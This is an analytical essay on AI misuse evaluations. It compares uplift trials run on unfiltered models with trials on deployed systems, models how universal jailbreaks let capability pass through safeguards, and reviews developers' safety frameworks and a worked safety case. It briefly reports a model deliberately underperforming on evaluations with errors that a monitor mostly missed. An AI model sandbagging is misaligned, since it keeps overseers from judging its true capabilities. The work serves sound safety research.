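A null result from an unfiltered model applies to the released version only if the unfiltered model can do everything the released one can. Usually it can, but OpenAI's helpful-only Astra scored slightly below the ordinary version at predicting the effects of protein mutations. The unfiltered model also needs the same tools. GPT-4 had no web browsing in OpenAI's 2024 trial, so a null result there could not have applied to a product that searches the web.

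The trial also needs enough people. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend recruiting enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, at the usual 5% significance level. If 2% of people complete a task with the internet and 8% complete it with a model, that takes about 340 people in each arm. Active Site's laboratory trial had about 76 per arm. Amazon's planning trial had 527 participants, but they were divided among four kinds of weapon, with three groups for each, which left 35 to 49 people per group. Amazon scored plans on scales, which takes fewer people than counting successes, but a trial with groups of that size could still miss small effects.

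When a trial finds no significant difference, Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to run an equivalence test before claiming safety. In this test, researchers decide in advance the largest effect they would tolerate, then try to show that the true effect is smaller. For example, the Bayesian analysis that Active Site's researchers chose after seeing their results gave a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 for the ratio on a typical task. That whole range is below a limit of 3, but part of it is above a limit of 2.

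A study's verdict also depends on its rule for declaring uplift. Gupta and colleagues, who ran the Amazon trial, compared people who planned with the model from the start with people who had only the internet. They also had some people write a plan without the model and revise it with the model the next day. They counted uplift as material only if both comparisons showed an improvement that was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and at least a tenth of the scale's range. For chemical weapons, the model improved the operational side of revised plans, but they still concluded that there was no material uplift.

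That rule protects a developer against false alarms. Anyone who uses a null result to clear a product also needs to guard against missing a real danger, and a model could be dangerous even if writing plans from scratch was the only task it helped people with. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm in this field, so they advise publishing the uncorrected p-values alongside the corrected ones.

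Elicitation is harder to guarantee. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for managing severe risks, calls for capability tests with the model's strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version that hardly ever refuses. Even then, OpenAI treats the score as a lower bound. In a human trial, the participants do much of the elicitation themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest varying how much training, computing power and practice participants get, since people who gain nothing in one afternoon might gain a lot after a month.

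The model might also underperform on purpose. Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators should either use a method that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. OpenAI's monitor missed most of Astra's deliberate errors, so evaluators may need to assume that upper limit when a model like Astra scores low.

Null results also go out of date, because a trial of mid-2025 models can't show that a model released in late 2026 gives no uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating how uplift has risen with benchmark scores in past trials, using that relationship to forecast uplift for new models, and running a human trial when the forecast exceeds a limit. This would be much faster than repeating every trial, but it needs many past trials that measured uplift in the same way. Anthropic doubled the time allowed for its virus-protocol task between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, and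 even that change made its results hard to compare.

Finally, the participants have to resemble the people the developer is worried about. In Amazon's biology trial, they had completed at least one college-level course in the life sciences but had not finished a degree in the field. They planned for an attacker working alone with $7,500. The null result for biology applies to people like these, and does not show that the same model is safe in the hands of a trained virologist, who could ask better questions and recognise a wrong answer.

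It is hard to name a published trial that meets all these conditions. A null result from an unfiltered model is still better evidence of safety than one from a deployed model, but only for the users, tools and effect size that the trial covered.

### How much of the gain gets through

When an unfiltered model does produce uplift, the deployed system will usually pass on some fraction of it. A simple formula shows what determines that fraction:

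d = b + [q·r + (1 − q)·s](u − b)

Here d is the success rate with the deployed system, b is the rate without the model and u is the rate with the unfiltered model, so u − b is the full gain. q is the share of users who bypass the safeguards, and r is the share of the full gain that remains after a jailbreak. s is the share of the full gain that everyone else gets, from questions the system answers without a jailbreak.

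Suppose 2% of people succeed without the model and 8% succeed with the unfiltered version, a gain of 6 percentage points. With the deployed system, a quarter of users bypass the safeguards and keep half of that gain, while the rest keep a fifth of it. The average share kept is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.275, or 27.5%. The deployed system therefore adds 1.65 points to the 2% baseline, which makes its success rate, d, 3.65%.

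If everyone starts using a universal jailbreak, q rises to 1 and d rises to 5%. The only protection left is that the jailbreak makes the answers worse. If someone then finds a jailbreak that doesn't make them worse, r is also 1 and d rises to 8%, so the deployed system is as useful to an attacker as the unfiltered one.

These numbers are invented, and no published study supplies all five for one model. An attack success rate can't be used directly as q, because it is a share of prompts or conversations rather than people. A multiple-choice test of a jailbroken model gives only a rough idea of r, because losing half of the model's accuracy could remove much more than half of its value to a novice who can't spot the errors.

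The formula also applies the same average gain to everyone, although people who bypass safeguards may gain more or less than the rest. Someone patient and resourceful enough to find a jailbreak may also be better at using the answers. Suppose the quarter who bypass the safeguards would gain 18 points from the unfiltered model and everyone else would gain 2. The average gain is still 6 points, but d is now 4.55%. Jailbreakers may instead gain less than others, because some are skilled with computers but have no laboratory experience. If the quarter who bypass the safeguards would gain only 3 points and everyone else 7, d falls to about 3.4%.

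In both cases, a universal jailbreak brings d to the same 5%, because getting past the safeguards no longer takes any skill. Attackers with laboratory skills but no skill at jailbreaking would benefit most, and they would have failed in a test of the safeguards run before the jailbreak spread.

### Danger thresholds and sufficient safeguards

Developers test an unfiltered version of the model to see whether it is capable enough to be dangerous, then ask whether the safeguards are good enough for release. They do not usually try to calculate d.

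Under OpenAI's framework, staff put the capability results in a Capabilities Report, and an internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has reached the High or Critical threshold.

If a model has reached the High or Critical capability threshold, OpenAI needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose different conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. A model at the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

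Under this framework, a large gain from an unfiltered model does not by itself block a release, and weak safeguards do not matter if the model is harmless. Developers can make three kinds of argument that safeguards will stop malicious users: the users can't get dangerous help from the model, monitoring will catch them in time, or they won't have access. Jailbreak tests mostly address the first argument, so a system with a known jailbreak might still pass if the monitoring were fast enough.

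The standard for passing is vague, though. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It asks staff to set a target for how well each safeguard should work, but gives no rule for deciding whether the combined results are good enough. A forum critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, approves of the direction but objects that "it's very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The objection is fair. For capabilities, the company sets scores in advance that indicate a model may have reached a threshold, although the final decision is a judgement based on all the evidence. The framework describes no comparable figure for the safeguards as a whole.

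In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that by August the company was revising it, after Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI then decided that Astra had reached that threshold. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* reports that this was the first time a model had triggered the tougher requirements, and that OpenAI planned to begin with a limited group of users. The two questions remain part of OpenAI's approach. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes checking at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

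Anthropic also ties its safeguards to capability thresholds. The planning trial did not settle whether Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protection, so the company activated its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards for the release without having shown that the model had crossed the threshold. When a developer responds to an inconclusive unfiltered test by acting as if the threshold has been crossed, the safety argument depends more on the safeguards.

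*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025, second public draft), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a similar division, listing measuring misuse risk and mitigating it as separate objectives. It warns that a low-cost benchmark may suggest a danger that more realistic tests don't confirm, and that safeguards are "often brittle", with few methods for judging how they would perform in the real world. A developer can therefore overestimate both the danger of its model and the strength of its safeguards, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

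### A worked safety case

Answering the two questions separately does not give an estimate of how much risk remains after release. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, some of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, show how a developer could make that estimate in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Theirs concerns a hypothetical company whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm without safeguards.

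The company starts with a helpful-only version of its model and asks experts to estimate how a novice's chance of success would grow with time spent on the project. It then gives a red team the safeguarded system and a set of harmful requests. The company records how long each member takes to get useful answers, grading every answer against what the helpful-only version would have given. It simulates account bans by telling members when they would have been banned and adding the time it would take to get a new account, which a separate team measures.

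The calculation treats safeguards as a delay. If n is the number of requests, Q the number a novice makes per day with the helpful-only model, and E(n) the total time spent evading safeguards, then

p_post(n/Q + E(n)) = p_pre(n/Q)

The right-hand side is the chance of success with the helpful-only model after n/Q days, the time it takes to make n requests. The left-hand side is the same chance for a user of the safeguarded model, who reaches it only after the extra time E(n).

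Suppose a novice has an 8% chance of success after making ten requests a day for 60 days. If evading the safeguards adds 90 days in total, the novice needs 150 days to reach an 8% chance, and an attacker who gives up after 100 days never reaches it. If someone can find a universal jailbreak in ten days and reuse it freely, the total falls to 70 days, which is within that attacker's limit. These figures are also invented, but they show why the time it takes to find one reusable jailbreak can matter more than the average success rate of many attempts.

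Clymer and colleagues turn the chance of success into an estimate of yearly risk:

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts, D is the damage from each success, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The developer calculates the risk R with the safeguarded model and again with no model, and the difference is the risk the release adds. Unlike a success rate from a trial, this calculation accounts for attackers who give up.

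The calculation requires some strong assumptions, including that attackers would send a safeguarded model the same requests, in the same order, as they would send a helpful-only one. Real attackers could instead ask innocent-looking questions, as some of the MIT students did. A red team working through a list of openly harmful requests would then overestimate the delay. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose conservative values.

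Clymer and colleagues also simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. The risk rises gradually because novices still need time to carry out their projects. In their example, it takes three months to cross the acceptable limit, so a developer that can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month stays below it. This is a good reason to keep looking for jailbreaks after release, and they want red teams to search the dark web for them as attackers would. But the three-month figure depends on the example's settings, and they say a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

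Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The most uncertain is probably the number of attempts, a. Risk is proportional to a, so if one expert expects ten attempts a year and another expects one, their risk estimates differ tenfold, and red-teaming can't narrow the gap. The method is more convincing for comparing two sets of safeguards on one model, since a and D are then the same for both.

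OpenAI has begun to use the term "safety case" for another purpose. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applies the term to the risks of training runs and calls a fully rigorous case an "aspirational north star".

### Where the two versions converge

The gap between unfiltered and deployed models depends on the developer's control over the model. A developer who publishes the weights gives up that control. Anyone can then run the model without classifiers or account monitoring, and retraining can cheaply remove its refusals. In the formula, q and r both approach 1 for people with the necessary skill, so the results of an unfiltered test apply to them almost directly.

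Testing an ordinary helpful-only version may understate the danger of releasing a model's weights, since someone with the weights can also train the model to be better at biology. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for fine-tuning in capability tests when the company plans to release weights. Under the framework, a weight release can also make earlier reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards inapplicable. Clymer and colleagues leave open-weight models out of their safety case. Their one-month response would not work for such models, because a developer cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

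Theft has the same effect on a model the developer never meant to publish. A thief who took a helpful-only checkpoint would not need to remove the refusals. For this reason, OpenAI's framework requires security controls while a High model is still in development, and NIST makes protection from unauthorised access a separate objective. But the people who benefit may differ from the participants in most trials. People who can steal a leading developer's weights and run them probably aren't novices, so trials with experts are more relevant unless the thief posts the weights online.

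Developers who offer trusted access deliberately narrow the gap between the unfiltered model and the deployed system. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is a trusted-access release of the same model as Claude Fable 5.1, with different safeguards. A test of the unfiltered model can therefore inform decisions about both releases, but each needs its own estimate of how much help gets through. Trials in which PhD biologists used a helpful-only model resemble a trusted user's situation much more than the public's, although trusted users may still face some restrictions.

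Choosing who can use a trusted-access model is the main protection for the public. OpenAI's framework accepts this as a safeguard if the people admitted will not use the model to cause severe harm. A jailbreak test can't establish that, so the developer would need to know how often its vetting admits someone with a false identity and how long the mistake would go unnoticed. The scientists who reached Claude through resellers and disguised accounts are a reason to measure both.

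The gap can also be small for an ordinary public model. If most of the useful help comes from questions that look harmless, such as those about routine laboratory work, s is close to 1 and an attacker has little reason to jailbreak the model. Developers could restrict what the public model answers, but students and scientists would then lose useful help too.

### Which version should a trial use?

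One advantage of testing an unfiltered model is that the result remains useful after the deployed system's classifiers change. The result also applies when somebody publishes a universal jailbreak. Planning for that seems prudent, because AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

Another advantage of testing the unfiltered model is that it requires fewer participants. In the invented example, researchers would need about 340 people in each arm to have a 95% chance of detecting the 6-point gain from the unfiltered model, but about 2,600 in each arm to have the same chance of detecting the 1.65 points that got through the safeguards. A trial just large enough to test the unfiltered model would almost certainly miss the uplift from the deployed one, and its null result might reassure people who should be worried.

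Testing the deployed system measures what users can get from it, which is what customers, regulators and potential victims care about. Attackers using that system may lose time to its safeguards, get worse answers because of contorted prompts, or have their accounts banned, and tests of a helpful-only model miss these obstacles. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend giving participants the same interface and interaction patterns as the real product. If policymakers assumed that every gain from an unfiltered model was available to the public, they could demand restrictions that greatly hinder biologists but barely affect attackers. Clymer and colleagues raise a similar worry about evaluations so cautious that they are "crying wolf".

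A trial could also randomly assign people to the internet alone, the deployed system or an unfiltered version. This would measure b, d and u with comparable people doing the same task. The share of the unfiltered version's gain that remains in the deployed system is (d − b) / (u − b), which is 27.5% in the example. Researchers could also see whether the people who jailbroke the model were the best at the task. OpenAI's 2024 trial included both versions but gave one to experts and the other to students, so its results don't show how the two differ for similar people.

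The combined design is expensive and requires giving an unfiltered model to people a developer may not trust with one. Harmless stand-in tasks and supervised sites would help with the trust problem. An easier task would require fewer participants but be less like a real attack. The measured share would still apply only to the jailbreaks that participants knew about at the time.

The developer should probably start with an adequately powered trial of the unfiltered model. If it shows no concerning uplift, there is little point in measuring how much the safeguards stop. If it does show concerning uplift, the developer should add an arm with the deployed system, because the size of the gap between the two systems affects the decision only in that case.

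### The marginal-risk objection

All of this may matter less than it seems if the task in the trial is a small part of what an attacker has to do. Peppin and colleagues argued in 2024 that access to information is only an early step towards a biological attack. They knew of no study that linked better access to information with success at the later steps. They cited some estimates that only 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. They wanted evaluators to analyse the whole chain of steps and to pay more attention to AI tools built for biology.

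They also noted that none of the studies they had found comparing a language model with the internet showed a significant increase in risk. On this view, testing an unfiltered model exaggerates the risk because it removes the safeguards a user would face and measures a step that may not be the one holding attackers back.

Suppose a model raises the chance of producing a workable plan from 20% to 60%, and the chance of completing everything after that is 1% with or without the model. The chance of overall success then rises from 0.2% to 0.6%. A gain of 40 percentage points in the trial becomes a gain of 0.4 points in overall success, so Peppin and colleagues are right that a planning score badly overstates the absolute risk. But the overall chance still triples, because difficult later steps, if they are independent of planning, reduce the absolute gain without changing the ratio.

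The steps may not be independent. If a model mainly helps people who would be hopeless in a laboratory, the overall chance will less than triple, but if it also helps in the laboratory, the chance will more than triple. Active Site ran its trial partly to find out, but the result was too uncertain to tell. At least one of the studies behind the original objection was also too small to rule out a worrying effect, and Vaccaro and colleagues' case for equivalence tests applies to it as much as to newer work. When researchers reported "no significant uplift" in 2024, they meant that they had not detected any, and they were testing weaker models than those now on sale.

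Comparing each new model only with the best existing one can also hide risk, because small increases can add up. OpenAI's High threshold in biology avoids this by using the tools available in 2021 as a fixed baseline.

OpenAI takes marginal risk into account when it sets its safeguards. Its framework lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. This is partly reasonable, because strict refusals achieve little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. But the strength of one company's safeguards can then depend on a competitor's conduct, so a jailbreak test from before such a change would be weak evidence about the product afterwards.

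Evaluators need to test unfiltered models to find out which steps a model could make easier, so the marginal-risk objection is a weak reason not to run those tests.

### What a report has to disclose

Readers can make these inferences only if the report identifies the version tested, and many reports don't do so clearly. Gupta and colleagues cite STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, whose developers found that no model report satisfied its criteria. Gupta and colleagues describe the model they tested as "a pre-release frontier model", which leaves it unclear whether it might have refused participants' requests.

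Under its framework, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the results, its reasons for releasing a model and, above the High threshold, information about the safeguards. The framework does not specifically require it to state which version of the model produced each result. OpenAI's system card for Astra often includes this information anyway, but an explicit requirement would make models and companies easier to compare.

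| What to disclose | What readers can't judge without it |
|---|---|
| Which safeguards were on, separately for refusal training, classifiers, account monitoring and access limits | Whether a low result reflects missing knowledge or blocked answers |
| The checkpoint tested, and any known differences in ability from the released model | Whether the result applies to the product at all |
| The tools, settings, time and training that participants had | How much further a determined user might get |
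| The number of refusals, how participants dealt with them and how the scoring treated them | How much the safeguards affected the score |
| Who took part, and what the control arm could use | Which attackers the result is about, and what the gain is relative to |
| Success rates in each arm with confidence intervals, and the largest effect the trial could have missed | Whether "no uplift" rules out a worrying effect |
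| The safeguards on the released system, the date of the latest jailbreak test and any changes since | How much of the gain could reach users now |

Developers have good reason to withhold some material, such as working jailbreaks, dangerous questions and the details of a successful plan. But labelling the tested model "helpful-only" or "classifiers off" doesn't help an attacker, and these labels are about as short as a vaguer phrase such as "safeguards removed".
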